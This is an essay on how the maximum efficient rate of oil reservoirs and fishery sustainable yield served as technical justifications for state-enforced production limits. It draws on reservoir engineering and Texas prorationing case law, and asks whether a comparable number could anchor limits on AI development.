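# Maximum efficient rate, maximum sustainable yield and the search for a comparable number for AI limits

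## Why limits backed by force look for a technical number

Twentieth-century governments used the maximum efficient rate (MER) of an oil reservoir and the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) of a fish stock to justify making producers take less than they could. The MER, developed by petroleum engineers, is roughly the fastest rate at which operators can pump a reservoir without losing oil they would otherwise have recovered. The MSY, developed by fishery biologists, is the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely. Both became grounds for *coercive limits*, which are ceilings that a state enforces on an activity by penalty, seizure or closure, whether or not the limited party agrees. People who want governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence are now looking for a comparable number, but it is not obvious that one exists.

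### The rule of capture and open access

Oil and fish posed the same problem because nobody owned them until somebody took them out. An oil reservoir usually lies under land that belongs to many people, and the oil moves through the rock towards whichever wells are drawing on it. American courts knew little about that movement when they had to decide who owned the oil, and they settled on the *rule of capture*. In the Texas lawyer Robert Hardwicke's 1935 wording, which the Texas Supreme Court later used, a landowner gets title to whatever oil or gas comes up through wells on the land, even if someone can prove that part of it came from next door. Kramer's *Unitization* recounts how the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, one of the first to adopt the rule, compared oil and gas to wild animals in 1889, so gas that strayed into a neighbour's well belonged to the neighbour. In 1907 a Pennsylvania court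 considered what the loser could do about it and answered, "Nothing; only go and do likewise."

The courts applied this broadly. In *Hague v. Wheeler* (1893), three owners had drilled into the same gas field. When one of them, who had no buyer, left a well open to the air, the others sued and lost.

Doing likewise meant crowding wells along the property line and running them at full capacity, which damaged the reservoir. Pressure from natural gas or water drives the oil towards the wells. Too many wells at full capacity release that pressure too early, leaving much of the oil in the ground for good or recoverable only at far higher cost, according to an account in the policy magazine Resources adapted from a 1968 book on American energy. This reduces *ultimate recovery*, the total oil a reservoir yields over its whole life. An owner who understood this might still have kept pumping, because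 slowing down alone would have left the oil to the neighbours' wells.

Fishing under *open access*, where anyone with a boat may fish and a fish belongs to whoever lands it, follows the same logic. The boat that catches one more fish keeps the gain, while every boat shares the loss from a smaller stock. The lecture notes for the University of Oslo's *Resource Economics* (2013) start from that split. In an invented bay, each boat lands 100 tonnes a season minus 5 tonnes for every boat at work, and running a boat costs as much as 20 tonnes of fish will fetch. Eight boats land 60 tonnes each and clear 40 after costs, which is the highest total profit the fleet can make. If a ninth boat joins, every boat lands 55 tonnes. The newcomer still clears 35, so it joins, but the other eight lose 5 each, or 40 together. Boats keep joining for the same reason until there are sixteen, each landing 20 tonnes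 and earning nothing after costs. Although no skipper has made a mistake, the fleet has doubled and the total catch has fallen from 480 tonnes to 320.

Gordon (1954) gave the classic account of this in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. Gordon argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation arose because the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus over costs that the owner of a good field can collect. Nobody owns the fishing ground, so nobody can charge for entry or turn boats away.

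### Why this much and not more

A state can enforce limits by turning boats away or shutting wells. An Indiana law of 1893 forbade drillers to let natural gas escape into the air for more than two days after finding it. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Ohio Oil Co. v. Indiana* (1900), reasoning that where many owners share one pool, the legislature may protect all of them from waste by one. A ceiling on oil that somebody wants to sell is more likely to be disputed than a limit on how much gas a driller may waste. Kramer mentions an Arkansas law of 1917 that forbade operators to draw more than 20 percent of a well's open-flow capacity, which is the amount it would produce if nothing restricted the flow. An operator held to 20 percent will ask why the limit couldn't be 25, because the extra oil is worth money.

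If the operators had agreed on the figure among themselves, their agreement would justify it. A limit backed by force binds people who never agreed to it, so the state must give them a reason for the amount as well as for the restraint.

The reason for a limit doesn't have to be exact, at least in court. McEvoy (1982), in *Scientific Research and the Twentieth-Century Fishing Industry*, describes a 1925 California case about quotas on fishmeal, which factories were making from whole sardines. The industry argued that the sardine supply had no apparent limit and that the state could show no imminent danger to it. The California Supreme Court considered this irrelevant and upheld the state Fish and Game Commission's authority to set quotas. McEvoy interprets the ruling to mean that "intelligent eyeballing" was legally enough.

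Politics was harder. Governors vetoed bills in 1915 and 1919 that would have let the commission limit catches. Its biologists were supposed to find the fishery's sustainable yield and warn when the industry reached it. They warned every year after 1930, but the fishery still collapsed in the 1940s. McEvoy attributes this to the strength of the interests that wanted more sardines and to the commission's lack of power. A better number might have helped the biologists' argument, but it would not have given them the authority they kept asking for.

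Officials still want a technical number, partly because it may be right and partly because a bargained figure invites more bargaining. Whoever made concessions last time wants them reversed, and everyone suspects that a rival got better terms. An engineer's figure should avoid this problem. In an interview with Florin, in *The Greatest Number*, the historian of science Theodore Porter described the ideal as a measure insulated from politics, and objective in the sense that any two experts would have arrived at it. The engineers and accountants Porter studied often stuck to rigid calculation because sceptical outsiders were watching, and would have used more judgement if left alone.

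Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, found similar motives in the American agencies that set limits on poisons. Congress gives an agency vague instructions, the public wants both lighter regulation and almost perfect safety, and industry and environmental groups are ready to sue over the result. A highly technical justification reduces the number of people who can comment on the limit. It also lets the agency shift blame. When critics attacked a draft standard for coke-oven emissions, the US workplace-safety agency could reply that it had followed the majority of its advisory committee. Wagner uses "science charade" to mean exaggerating what science contributed to a limit to avoid answering for the policy choice behind it.

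Experts can also disagree, particularly when they have different employers. In the New Deal years, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation each produced cost-benefit figures that matched its own mandate, flood control for the Corps and irrigation for the Bureau, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Porter.

### The parts of a technical anchor

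A *technical anchor* is a number from science or engineering practice that a government uses to justify where it sets a binding limit. It depends on four things: a measured quantity, a model that links the quantity to some harm or loss, a rule that turns the estimate into a limit, and a body that people trust to make the estimate. For a chemical in drinking water, the quantity is the concentration, and toxicologists provide a model that relates each concentration to a number of illnesses. The rule might be that no more than one person in a million should come to harm, and an agency or a scientific panel makes the estimate.

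Measuring is usually the easy part, and the model can be much less reliable. Experiments can show how many nasal tumours high doses of formaldehyde cause in mice, but when Wagner wrote, science could not establish what low doses do to people. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term *trans-science* for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Different guesses at the answers can change a risk estimate enormously. In one estimate that Wagner cites, for the solvent perchloroethylene, experts tried two values for each of three trans-scientific assumptions, and the results differed by a factor of 35,000.

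The rule is a choice rather than a finding, and so is a threshold such as one in a million. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) points out that how much risk to tolerate is a question outside pure science. Every anchor therefore includes a judgement, but it makes clear where that judgement is made. Once lawmakers have set the tolerable loss, the measurement and the model determine the limit, and anyone who objects to the limit has to challenge the tolerable loss, the measurement or the model instead of just asking for more.

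That discipline can be slow. By Wagner's count, US agencies had by 1987 issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that science-based laws on toxic substances called for. Congress increasingly turned to limits based on what the best available equipment can achieve, and these produced about three times as many final standards in the same time.

Other kinds of number can be mistaken for an anchor, and a quick way to tell them apart is to ask why the limit couldn't be ten percent higher. For a *negotiated quota*, the answer is that the parties agreed on this figure, and perhaps that they will reopen it next year. For a *focal point*, a value on which parties converge because it is salient, such as a round number, an even split or last year's figure, the answer is that any other value would restart the argument. A *proxy* is an easily observed quantity that stands in for something harder to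 observe, as a car's engine size might stand in for its driver's recklessness. A higher value suggests more danger, but nothing in the proxy marks where to stop. Only an anchor can be defended with a fact about the world, such as how much oil would be left in the ground at a higher rate. In practice the categories overlap, since many anchors measure a proxy and negotiators often haggle even when an anchor is available.

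### A road speed limit as a test case

Most people already live under a numerical limit backed by force, the speed limit. According to IIHS, the road-safety institute that US car insurers fund, American traffic engineers relied heavily for decades on the 85th-percentile speed, which is the speed that 85 percent of vehicles do not exceed when traffic flows freely. This method seems to have all four parts of an anchor. Engineers measure how fast cars go, assume that 85 percent of drivers are careful enough not to go too fast for the conditions, post a limit close to the 85th-percentile speed, and are regarded as experts on roads.

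The assumption is weak. Grembek, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Research Synthesis for AB 2363 Zero Traffic Fatalities Task Force*, traced the practice to the late 1930s and found no empirical study showing that the 85th-percentile speed is best for safety. *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* likewise reports no strong evidence that this speed has the lowest crash rate on every type of road. Drivers also underestimate their own speed, by about 10 percent at 70 mph and by up to 30 percent at 35 mph.

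Worse, a limit based on the behaviour of the people it should restrain can keep rising until it no longer restrains them. Suppose about half of all drivers exceed any posted limit. The 85th percentile speed is then above the limit, so engineers raise the limit to match it. Half the drivers exceed the new limit, and the next survey produces a still higher figure.

Physics offers a firmer starting point. A moving car carries kinetic energy of ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so a car at 60 km/h has four times the energy it had at 30, and a human body can absorb only a limited amount. A much-cited set of curves from Wramborg's 2005 conference paper puts the chance of death at 10 percent when a car hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h, or another car side-on at 50 or head-on at 70. New Zealand and Australia adopted the curves, which appear to let a legislature choose a tolerable risk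 of death and read off the matching impact speed. But Wramborg's paper gives no sources for them, as Grembek and colleagues note. Later work on severe injuries ranked head-on crashes as the most dangerous kind between cars, while Wramborg ranked them as the least dangerous. A review of eleven studies of pedestrian deaths judged only two to be methodologically robust, and the studies' estimates of the risk at 50 km/h differ widely.

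The science is firm that faster impacts kill more people, but much less certain about how many die at a given speed. Whoever writes the law has to choose the 10 percent. An association of US city transport officials recommends limits of 10 to 25 mph for most city streets, and the roadside sign carries a round number from within that range. Police still enforce such limits every day. A loose scientific basis may be enough when obeying delays a driver by a few minutes. An oil company that must leave its wells half shut will want to examine the curve more closely, and can afford to hire experts to do so.

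### The AI terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers build it in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust billions of internal settings until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. The result is a *base model*. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The computing used in a training run is usually measured in total FLOPs. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models.

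In 2026 people began to propose specific quantities on which to base a limit on AI, including the prediction error of base models and the speed of AI research. A government that adopted one would have to explain to the companies it restricted, and to any rival government it wanted to join in, why it set the limit at that level.

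## What the maximum efficient rate of an oil reservoir is

Each oil reservoir has its own maximum efficient rate, if it has one at all, because the rate at which pumping starts to waste oil depends on what is pushing the oil out. Oil has no energy of its own. It sits between grains of sandstone or in cracks in limestone, alongside a film of water. Tarner (1955), in *Reservoir Mechanics*, a petroleum engineer's introduction for lawyers, compared the rock to a barrel full of potatoes, which still has room for about a third of a barrel of water.

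### What pushes oil to a well

Oil flows to a well because the fluids in the reservoir rock are under pressure. The well creates a point of low pressure, and the fluids expand towards it. Tarner gives initial pressures of 200 to 500 pounds per square inch (psi) for shallow reservoirs and 4,000 to 8,000 psi for deep ones.

In a *dissolved-gas drive*, natural gas in the oil forms bubbles when the pressure drops, like the carbon dioxide in a fizzy drink, and the bubbles force oil out. Tarner put recovery at 15 to 30 percent of the oil originally in the rock, and a document in a New Mexico Oil Conservation Division case file gives 10 to 25 percent where gravity doesn't help. The textbook chapter *Undersaturated Oil Reservoirs* describes a nearly flat reservoir, the Gloyd-Mitchell zone, whose oil held 627 cubic feet of gas per barrel. Its operators ran the wells at high rates, output fell quickly,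 and the estimated recovery was 20 percent.

Some reservoirs contain more gas than the oil can dissolve, and the surplus forms a *gas cap* above the oil. As wells remove oil from below, the cap expands and pushes the remaining oil down towards them. Raza, Gholami and colleagues, in *Primary recovery factor as a function of production rate*, simulated a reservoir of this kind and recovered about 30 percent of the oil. Operators can recover more from a steeply tilted reservoir by pumping gas back into the cap and letting gravity drain the oil. Tarner puts recovery by that method at 35 to 50 percent.

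In a *water drive*, the oil rests on an *aquifer*, a large body of water-filled rock. Water moves in as oil leaves, which keeps the pressure up, and it flushes the pores more thoroughly than gas does. Tarner estimated that flushing with water recovers 30 to 60 percent of the oil. Most reservoirs lack a natural water drive strong enough to displace the oil on its own, so operators often inject water. All these ranges are loose, and Tarner knew of fields that yielded as little as 5 percent of their oil and others that yielded 80 percent.

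### How fast pumping strands oil

If operators take oil out faster than gas or water can replace it, the pressure in the reservoir falls. When it reaches the *bubble point*, gas starts to leave the oil. The first bubbles help by expanding and pushing oil ahead of them. As more gas comes out, the bubbles join into continuous paths, and gas flows along these to the wells far more easily than oil does. Each barrel of oil then comes up with more gas, which reduces the pressure available to move the remaining oil. That oil has also lost its dissolved gas, so it is thicker and harder to move.

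Gas and water from outside the oil can also bypass it, as the economist Stephen McDonald explained in *Unit Operation of Oil Reservoirs As an Instrument of Conservation* (1973). When production is slow enough, gravity keeps the gas above the oil and the water below it, and both advance as a front that sweeps the oil towards the wells. Above a critical rate, which McDonald identified with the MER, gravity can no longer keep them apart, so the gas and water cut channels through the oil and leave pockets of it behind. The effect is worse when the oil is much thicker than the water, because the water then advances in thin fingers, according to Energy Skeptic's *The difference between depletion and decline rate in oil fields*, a set of notes on a 2014 paper by Höök and colleagues.

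Oil can also be lost by moving upwards. If an operator drills into the gas cap and sells the gas, the pressure there drops and oil rises into previously dry rock, which soaks it up and holds it. Tarner described operators who produced gas so fast that oil eventually reached their gas wells, a practice known as "blowing a well into oil". They gained oil, but the reservoir as a whole yielded less because the oil had to wet a lot of dry rock on the way.

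An operator can inject water or gas later and recover some of the stranded oil, but McDonald pointed out that this may no longer be profitable once the natural pressure has gone.

### The words in the definition that are not physics

California's legislature took cost into account in its definition. The California Public Resources Code's *Recommendation Of Maximum Efficient Rates Of Production* (2007) defines the MER as the highest daily rate that a pool can sustain "economically", from "existing wells and facilities", for "a reasonable period", without loss of "economically recoverable" oil. The older federal definition for offshore fields, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for production rates*, is the maximum "sustainable" daily rate that permits "economic development and depletion" of the reservoir "without detriment to ultimate recovery".

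Both definitions are based on a physical limit, above which faster pumping leaves more oil in the ground. But several of their other terms are imprecise enough that two competent engineers could calculate different rates for the same reservoir.

The word "economically" makes the definition depend on the price of oil. A company closes a well when the oil no longer pays for running it, so a higher price keeps wells open longer and raises the amount of oil that counts as recoverable. Any estimate of "ultimate recovery", the federal phrase, also depends on the price, although the phrase sounds purely physical. Harrell and Cronquist's *Estimation of Primary Reserves of Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Condensate* explains that engineers count as reserves only what a company can produce commercially "under stated economic and operating conditions".

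The phrase "existing wells and facilities" makes the limit depend on what the company has built. When a well produces quickly, water rises towards it in a cone. If the company spreads the same total output over more wells, each produces more slowly and the water stays lower, so the MER goes up although the rock is unchanged. Water-injection equipment can raise the MER further. The federal definition doesn't mention existing equipment, which leaves open whether an engineer should assume the existing wells or those a sensible operator would drill.

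No measurement can settle whether "a reasonable period" means five years or thirty. The length matters because an aquifer that can supply enough water to maintain the reservoir's pressure for five years may be unable to do so later.

### A worked example

A schematic reservoir with a water drive shows how an engineer gets from measurements to a limit. Assume that water flows in at a rate proportional to how far the pressure has fallen:

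water inflow = *J* × (initial pressure − current pressure)

Here *J* measures how readily the aquifer responds. Suppose it is 20 barrels a day per psi of pressure drop, and the reservoir starts at 1,600 psi. If the wells withdraw 8,000 barrels a day, the pressure falls by 400 psi to 1,200 psi, where inflow matches withdrawal and the pressure holds steady.

Faster withdrawal lowers the steady pressure. Suppose gas starts to leave the oil at 750 psi, so the engineer sets that as the minimum pressure. The largest permissible drop is 1,600 − 750 = 850 psi, so the highest rate that keeps the pressure from falling below the minimum is 20 × 850 = 17,000 barrels a day.

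The accuracy of that result depends on *J*, which nobody can measure directly. The engineer must infer it from how the pressure responded to past production. Suppose the wells have been withdrawing 6,000 barrels a day and the gauge reads 1,300 psi. The drop is 300 psi, which gives a *J* of 20. But if the pressure was still falling at the time of the reading and later settles at 1,200 psi, *J* is really 15. The highest safe rate is then 15 × 850 = 12,750 barrels a day, so a reading 100 psi too high inflated the limit by a third. If the state had already approved 17,000 barrels a day, the pressure would sink to about 470 psi, far below the floor.

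Readings like that are hard to get right. *Application of Reservoir Engineering to Field Operation*, by Henderson, Newmeyer and colleagues, was the work of an industry task force whose members came mostly from oil companies. It advised shutting wells in for the same length of time before every pressure survey, so that changes in the readings reflect the reservoir and not the method. It also reported that most operators producing at capacity felt they couldn't afford to shut down for tests, so the data for deciding how much oil to pump got worse as the market for oil improved. Under the older offshore rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Oil and gas production rates*, operators also proposed the MER themselves, with supporting information, for the regulator to approve.

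Regulators can deal with the uncertainty by setting a low rate at first. *Oil and Gas Conservation in Saskatchewan*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, recommends that they restrict output from a new pool until they have a reasonable grasp of how it behaves.

This example is simplified. A real aquifer is finite, so its pressure declines and *J* is not constant. The 17,000 barrels include any water and gas that the wells bring up, measured at reservoir pressure, so there is less oil for sale. The formula also uses a single pressure for the whole reservoir, although the pressure is lowest around the wells, where gas may start to escape while the average is still above 750 psi. Nor does the formula give the loss from exceeding the limit. At 18,700 barrels a day, ten percent more, the pressure would settle at 665 psi and some gas would leave the oil. To find out how many barrels would be lost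 as a result, the engineer needs a fuller model of the reservoir. In some reservoirs, the loss is close to zero.

### Reservoirs that tolerate fast pumping

Raza and colleagues simulated a reservoir with 211 million barrels of oil in place and compared production at 5,000 and 30,000 barrels a day under different drive mechanisms.

| Drive | Recovery at 5,000 barrels a day | Recovery at 30,000 barrels a day | Year production ends, slow and fast |
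|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved gas | 19.4% | 19.2% | 2023 and 2006 |
| Gas cap | 29.9% | 29.1% | 2035 and 2006 |
| Weak water drive | 45% | 27% | 2052 and 2006 |
| Strong water drive | 68% | 61% | 2080 and 2012 |

Raising the production rate sixfold made almost no difference to oil recovery with dissolved gas and little with a gas cap, but it reduced recovery by two-fifths with a weak water drive. This fits the worked example, since a weak aquifer has a low *J* and fast pumping soon removes oil faster than water can replace it. Raza and colleagues simulated a typical reservoir rather than a real field, so they had no production history to check the simulation against. They compared only two rates, so they could show that the weak-water reservoir is sensitive to rate but not where between 5,000 and 30,000 the serious losses begin, which a regulator would need to know.

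Most other studies of dissolved-gas drives also found that fast production does little harm, and some found a benefit. Morse and Whiting (1970) included gravity in their calculations and concluded that a higher rate generally gives a higher recovery. *Effect of Depletion Rate on Performance of Solution Gas Drive* reports laboratory tests on heavy oil with recoveries of 12 to 30 percent, which were higher in the faster runs. But Raza and colleagues cite a 2001 textbook by Laurie Dake with nearly the opposite view, that the rate matters only for dissolved-gas and gas-cap drives and has no effect when water floods the reservoir.

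High demand had raised oil output in Alberta, and with it the worry that faster production would reduce the total amount recovered. In *A Study of the Sensitivity of Oil Recovery to Production Rate*, Beveridge, Coats and colleagues (1974) simulated five of the province's pools and found no case in which it did. In one set of runs, recovery rose from 41 percent at the slowest rate to 52 percent at four times that rate.

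The biggest gains in the results are partly due to when the simulations stopped. In the Rainbow pool, a tenfold increase in rate raised recovery from 20 to 34 percent, but the slow well was still producing 36 barrels of oil a day when the run ended after 164 years. The comparison is fairer when both wells run until their oil flow falls to the same low level, and the gap then nearly disappears. Recovery rose from 52.0 to 52.9 percent in the Swan Hills pool at ten times the rate, and from 63.5 to 64.2 percent in the Simonette pool at five times the rate. These small differences are good evidence that faster production did not reduce recovery in those pools, but only weak evidence that it increased it.

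The maximum efficient rate also depends on how much water the operator can handle. By the end of the fast Swan Hills run, the well was producing more than 1,000 barrels of water with every barrel of oil, compared with about 100 in the slow run. Beveridge and colleagues assumed that an operator would handle all this water. They acknowledged that recovery in the Simonette pool would depend on the rate if operators couldn't handle any water.

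These results are broadly compatible with the large loss that Raza and colleagues found under a weak water drive. In every Alberta case, water from injection or a strong enough aquifer kept the pressure up, so the wells could not withdraw fluid faster than water replaced it. Installing injection pumps may therefore leave a reservoir that had a clear MER without one.

Field experience supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is thinner. In *Increasing Withdrawal Rates Add Oil Reserves in Java Sea Area*, Ventura and Temansja (1991) reported on 37 offshore wells where their company had changed the pumps. Withdrawal rose at 36 of them, and they estimated that this added 183,000 barrels of recoverable oil per well, with no sign of lost recovery. The estimate is the operator's own forecast, extrapolated from each well's decline.

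The US offshore regulator gradually reached a similar view. It began requiring an MER for producing reservoirs in 1974, during an oil shortage, and in 1988 limited the requirement to "sensitive" reservoirs, according to NOIA's *MMS Proposes Rewrite of OCS Oil and Gas Production Requirements* (2007), a notice from the offshore industry's trade association. By 2007 the regulator had concluded from 25 years of experience that it could drop most rate limits without significant harm to conservation. Its definition of a sensitive reservoir had also been circular, since it meant one that loses oil at high rates, and a high rate meant one above the MER. Under the current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *May the Regional Supervisor limit my well or reservoir production rates?*, an official may still set an MER, but only after determining that an excessive rate could harm ultimate recovery.

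### The cost of waiting

McDonald objected that the MER measures efficiency in barrels and leaves out what people give up by waiting for them. Even where slower pumping recovers more oil, the extra oil later may not be worth the oil that consumers go without now. (Economists object to maximum sustainable yield on similar grounds.) McDonald proposed to define conservation as the production schedule that maximizes the oil's present value, discounting future income at the prevailing interest rate. On that definition, a producer should delay pumping a barrel only if the discounted gain from waiting exceeds the income given up today.

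In the weak-water-drive runs of Raza and colleagues, the reservoir yields 95 million barrels over 52 years when produced at 5,000 barrels a day. At 30,000 barrels a day, it yields 57 million in a little over five years and leaves the other 38 million in the ground. If the price of oil only keeps pace with inflation and we ignore production costs, the fast schedule is worth nearly 50 percent more than the slow one at an interest rate of 5 percent after inflation. The slow schedule is worth more only if that interest rate is below about 2.5 percent. Some rate of production in between might well be worth more than either, but the physics of the reservoir alone can't determine it, because it changes with the interest rate.

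Engineers could reply that they never meant to maximise recovery whatever the cost. Henderson and colleagues described the aim as maximum recovery "commensurate with sound economics", and wrote that for many reservoirs an engineer can put a money value on efficient practice. *Rim Oil Economic Maximum Efficient Rate and Reserve Potential Evaluation* sets out a way to calculate an "economic" MER for thin layers of oil, where it is often impractical to keep wells below the rate at which water or gas breaks through.

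The word "economically" in the California definition answers part of the objection, because it excludes a barrel that would cost more to produce than it sells for. But the definition still includes a barrel that will make a small profit in fifty years, and gives it the same weight as one produced tomorrow. An engineer can fix this by adding a discount rate, but the result then depends on a price forecast and a choice of interest rate, and an operator can dispute both without knowing any geology.

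Under the rule of capture, operators pump too fast even by the present-value test, because part of what each one gains comes from under the neighbours' land. McDonald proposed requiring the owners of each reservoir to run it as a single unit. A single operator would bear the whole cost of any oil left behind and would weigh it against the cost of waiting, so McDonald thought the state could then abolish its limits on production rates.

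## How the maximum efficient rate was used in law and politics

From the late 1920s, Texas limited how much oil each well could produce, through *prorationing*. As Kramer explains in *Basic Conservation Principles and Practices* (2006), a state commission decides how much oil the state may produce in a given period, divides that total among the fields, and then divides each field's share among its leases and wells. A well's share is its *allowable*. The commission in Texas was the Railroad Commission, which the state had set up to regulate railways. Texas never forced the owners of a reservoir to run it as a single unit, which was the remedy McDonald later proposed.

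A state that wanted to defend such limits in court had to show that they prevented waste. Lawyers distinguished *physical waste* from *economic waste*. Physical waste is oil or gas that is lost, whether it stays in the rock or leaks, burns or evaporates at the surface. Economic waste is production beyond what buyers want at the going price. Oklahoma had included economic waste in a 1915 conservation law, after two new fields flooded its market. Texas told its commission to prevent waste but excluded economic waste from the definition.

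The commission's early orders made people doubt that it was observing the distinction. According to *History of Proration*, a chronology filed as an exhibit at a New Mexico hearing, the commission based a 1929 order for the Panhandle field on market demand. In August 1930 it capped the whole state at 750,000 barrels a day on the same basis. The geologist David Donoghue (1931), in *Unit Operation of Oil Pool*, saw little merit in prorationing in the older and smaller Texas fields, except that it divided a reduced market fairly among the producers.

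### East Texas in 1931

In October 1930 drillers found the East Texas field, then the largest in the country. The commission's first order for it took effect on 1 May 1931. By then, according to *History of Proration*, the field was producing a million barrels a day, a third of national output, and the price of oil had dropped to $1.04 a barrel. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* puts output that summer at about 600,000 barrels a day. Either amount was far more than the market could absorb, and the price kept falling.

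Producers from outside Texas challenged the order in federal court, in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission*. Judge Hutcheson's opinion described the order as part of a programme the commission had started in August 1930. That was two months before the field was discovered, so the programme could hardly have come from a study of its reservoir. In July 1931 the court struck the order down, concluding that the commission was using physical waste as a pretext for limiting supply to demand and keeping prices up, which Texas law gave it no power to do.

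The legislature responded by forbidding the commission to consider market demand. Days later, on 17 August, Governor Ross Sterling, a founder of Humble Oil, declared East Texas in a state of insurrection and sent in troops to shut every well. The US Supreme Court later ruled that no emergency had justified this. Time's *East Texas Prorated* reported that the field reopened after 19 days, with each of its 1,800 or so wells limited to 225 barrels a day.

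That makes about 400,000 barrels a day for the field, which matches the total in the commission's new order. In February 1932 the commission cut the total to 325,000 barrels a day and each well's allowable to 75, which implies there were more than 4,300 wells. Every well got the same allowable regardless of how much it could produce, so an owner who wanted more oil had to drill another well. The commission then had to divide the total into smaller shares.

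None of these figures was a maximum efficient rate. Engineers infer that rate from a field's pressure history, and drillers had found the East Texas field only sixteen months before the last of these orders. There was still a good case for some limit, because water pushed the oil through the reservoir from the west and the pressure fell as the wells drew oil out. Fast pumping therefore risked stranding a great deal of oil.

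### Market demand as a measure of waste

In May 1932 the US Supreme Court ruled on Oklahoma's law in *Champlin v. Corporation Commission*. The Champlin company objected to a limit based on what the market would take. The court upheld the limit because it accepted that producing more than the market would take led to physical waste. Producers have to store oil that nobody is ready to buy, and in the 1930s much of it sat in open tanks and pits, where it could evaporate, leak or catch fire. Oil is also lost underground, because an owner who has a buyer drains oil from under the land of neighbours who don't, and they respond by pumping too. The court therefore considered holding output to reasonable market demand a proper way to prevent waste, and considered the effect on price incidental.

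A Texas appeals court had used similar reasoning two months earlier to uphold the Panhandle order of 1929. The decisions allowed a state to justify a limit as a way to prevent physical waste, but set the amount from a forecast of sales. Even if an engineer said that a field could safely produce twice as much, that would no longer be enough to defeat the limit.

In November 1932 Texas reversed itself in a special session. The new act on the production, transport and storage of oil and gas, printed in the Texas Legislature's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933*, let the commission treat production beyond reasonable market demand as waste. By the end of December the commission was relying on the act to set a gas field's daily allowable at the amount that would meet daily demand.

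The courts did not accept everything the commission called conservation. In 1937 Justice Brandeis wrote the opinion that upheld an injunction against one of its gas orders for the Panhandle. The court later explained that the order was meant to make companies with a market for their gas buy from companies without one, and that it had nothing to do with preventing waste or protecting the owners' shares of a common pool.

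State limits were also easy to evade, because an operator could pump more than the allowable and sell the surplus across the state line as "hot oil". The Connally Act of 1935 made it a federal offence to ship such oil between states. Congress let each state set its own limit and provided only the enforcement. In the same year it approved a compact among the oil states, which says that limiting production to stabilise or fix the price is not one of its purposes.

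### What the Supreme Court did when experts disagreed

By 1938 the East Texas field had about 25,800 wells sharing 522,000 barrels a day. Under the commission's formula, a well's daily allowable was 2.32 percent of its *hourly potential*, the amount it could produce in an hour if nothing restricted the flow. A well running wide open would have used up its day's allowable in less than a minute and a half. However, a Texas statute protected wells too weak to survive a cut, and the commission had also guaranteed a minimum of 20 barrels a day to any well that could produce it. Three-quarters of the wells were allowed 20 barrels a day, and the strongest averaged less than 22.

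Rowan & Nichols, a company with strong wells in the deep, rich part of the field, sued. It argued that the amount of oil under each lease should determine the lease's share, and that a nearly flat allowance let owners who had crowded wells onto small plots drain their neighbours. Two lower courts agreed. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1940), where the commission's experts replied that nobody could reliably measure the oil beneath a particular tract. They added that oil was moving steadily eastward through the field, so the company's proposal would give the company more than its fair share.

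Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, declined to decide who was right. He reasoned that knowledge in this area was still changing and that even specialists were making inferences close to conjecture. He concluded that judges should not overrule the commission, even given "convincing proof that a different result would have been better". Three justices dissented. They thought the company was claiming that the state had confiscated its property, and that a court had to test that claim even though the technical question was difficult.

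While the first case was on appeal, the commission had written a new order that took more account of the reservoir, with a formula that included the pressure at the bottom of each well and the quality of the surrounding sand. But the 20-barrel minimum still used up about three-quarters of the new total of 691,000 barrels, so the improved formula affected only the remaining quarter. The company sued again, and the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against it in the second *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1941).

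This time the opinion gave examples of how uncertain the numbers were. An expert for the company had estimated that 3.18 billion barrels of recoverable oil were left in the field, a billion more than the same expert had estimated in another case a year earlier. Everyone agreed that small wells needed some minimum to protect their owners' investment, but nobody had shown that mathematics could determine whether that minimum should be 20 barrels.

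Both cases were about how to divide the field's total, and the court treated the total itself as "incontestably valid" under *Champlin*. The commission won because the legislature had given it the decision and it had followed proper procedure, so a weak estimate was as safe in court as a strong one. This is awkward for anyone hoping that an engineering number will settle disputes. The judges deferred to the trusted body, the fourth part of a technical anchor, and hardly examined the other three parts.

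### Eight days a month

The MER came closest to its textbook role during the Second World War, when governments wanted more oil and had no reason to protect the price. The Petroleum Administration for War, the federal agency in charge of oil supply, used engineers' estimates of MERs as ceilings on the production it asked for. In California, where no state commission had the power to limit output, the agency imposed limits itself. The aim was to avoid damaging reservoirs that the armed forces might need the following year. Demand still pushed some fields above their MERs towards the end of the war.

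After the war, when supply recovered, market demand again became the tighter limit. *Production Control in the Petroleum Industry* (Vafai, 1971) gives a simplified account of how a state commission set this limit. Refiners and other buyers told the commission how much oil they expected to need in the next period. The commission adjusted these figures for imports, stocks and production in other states, using national forecasts from the US Bureau of Mines as a guide. The result was the amount that the state's wells were allowed to produce.

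In Texas the commission applied this amount by varying the number of days each month on which wells could produce. A well's limit for the month was its daily allowable multiplied by the number of producing days. Kramer notes that operators could spread this output over the whole month. Suppose a well's daily allowable was 100 barrels, equal to its MER. In a month with eight producing days it could produce 800 barrels, or about 27 a day on average, while its MER would have permitted nearly four times as much.

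Texas wells ran at their full allowable in 1948, but only for about 20 days a month in the early 1950s, about ten in 1958 and eight in 1962. The commission then switched from days to percentages, and the figure rose as demand caught up with supply, though it was still below 50 percent in 1968. In April 1972 the commission raised it to 100 percent, and market demand stopped limiting Texas output. The reservoir rock had not changed since 1962, so the rise in the limit cannot have reflected how fast the wells could produce without damaging the reservoirs.

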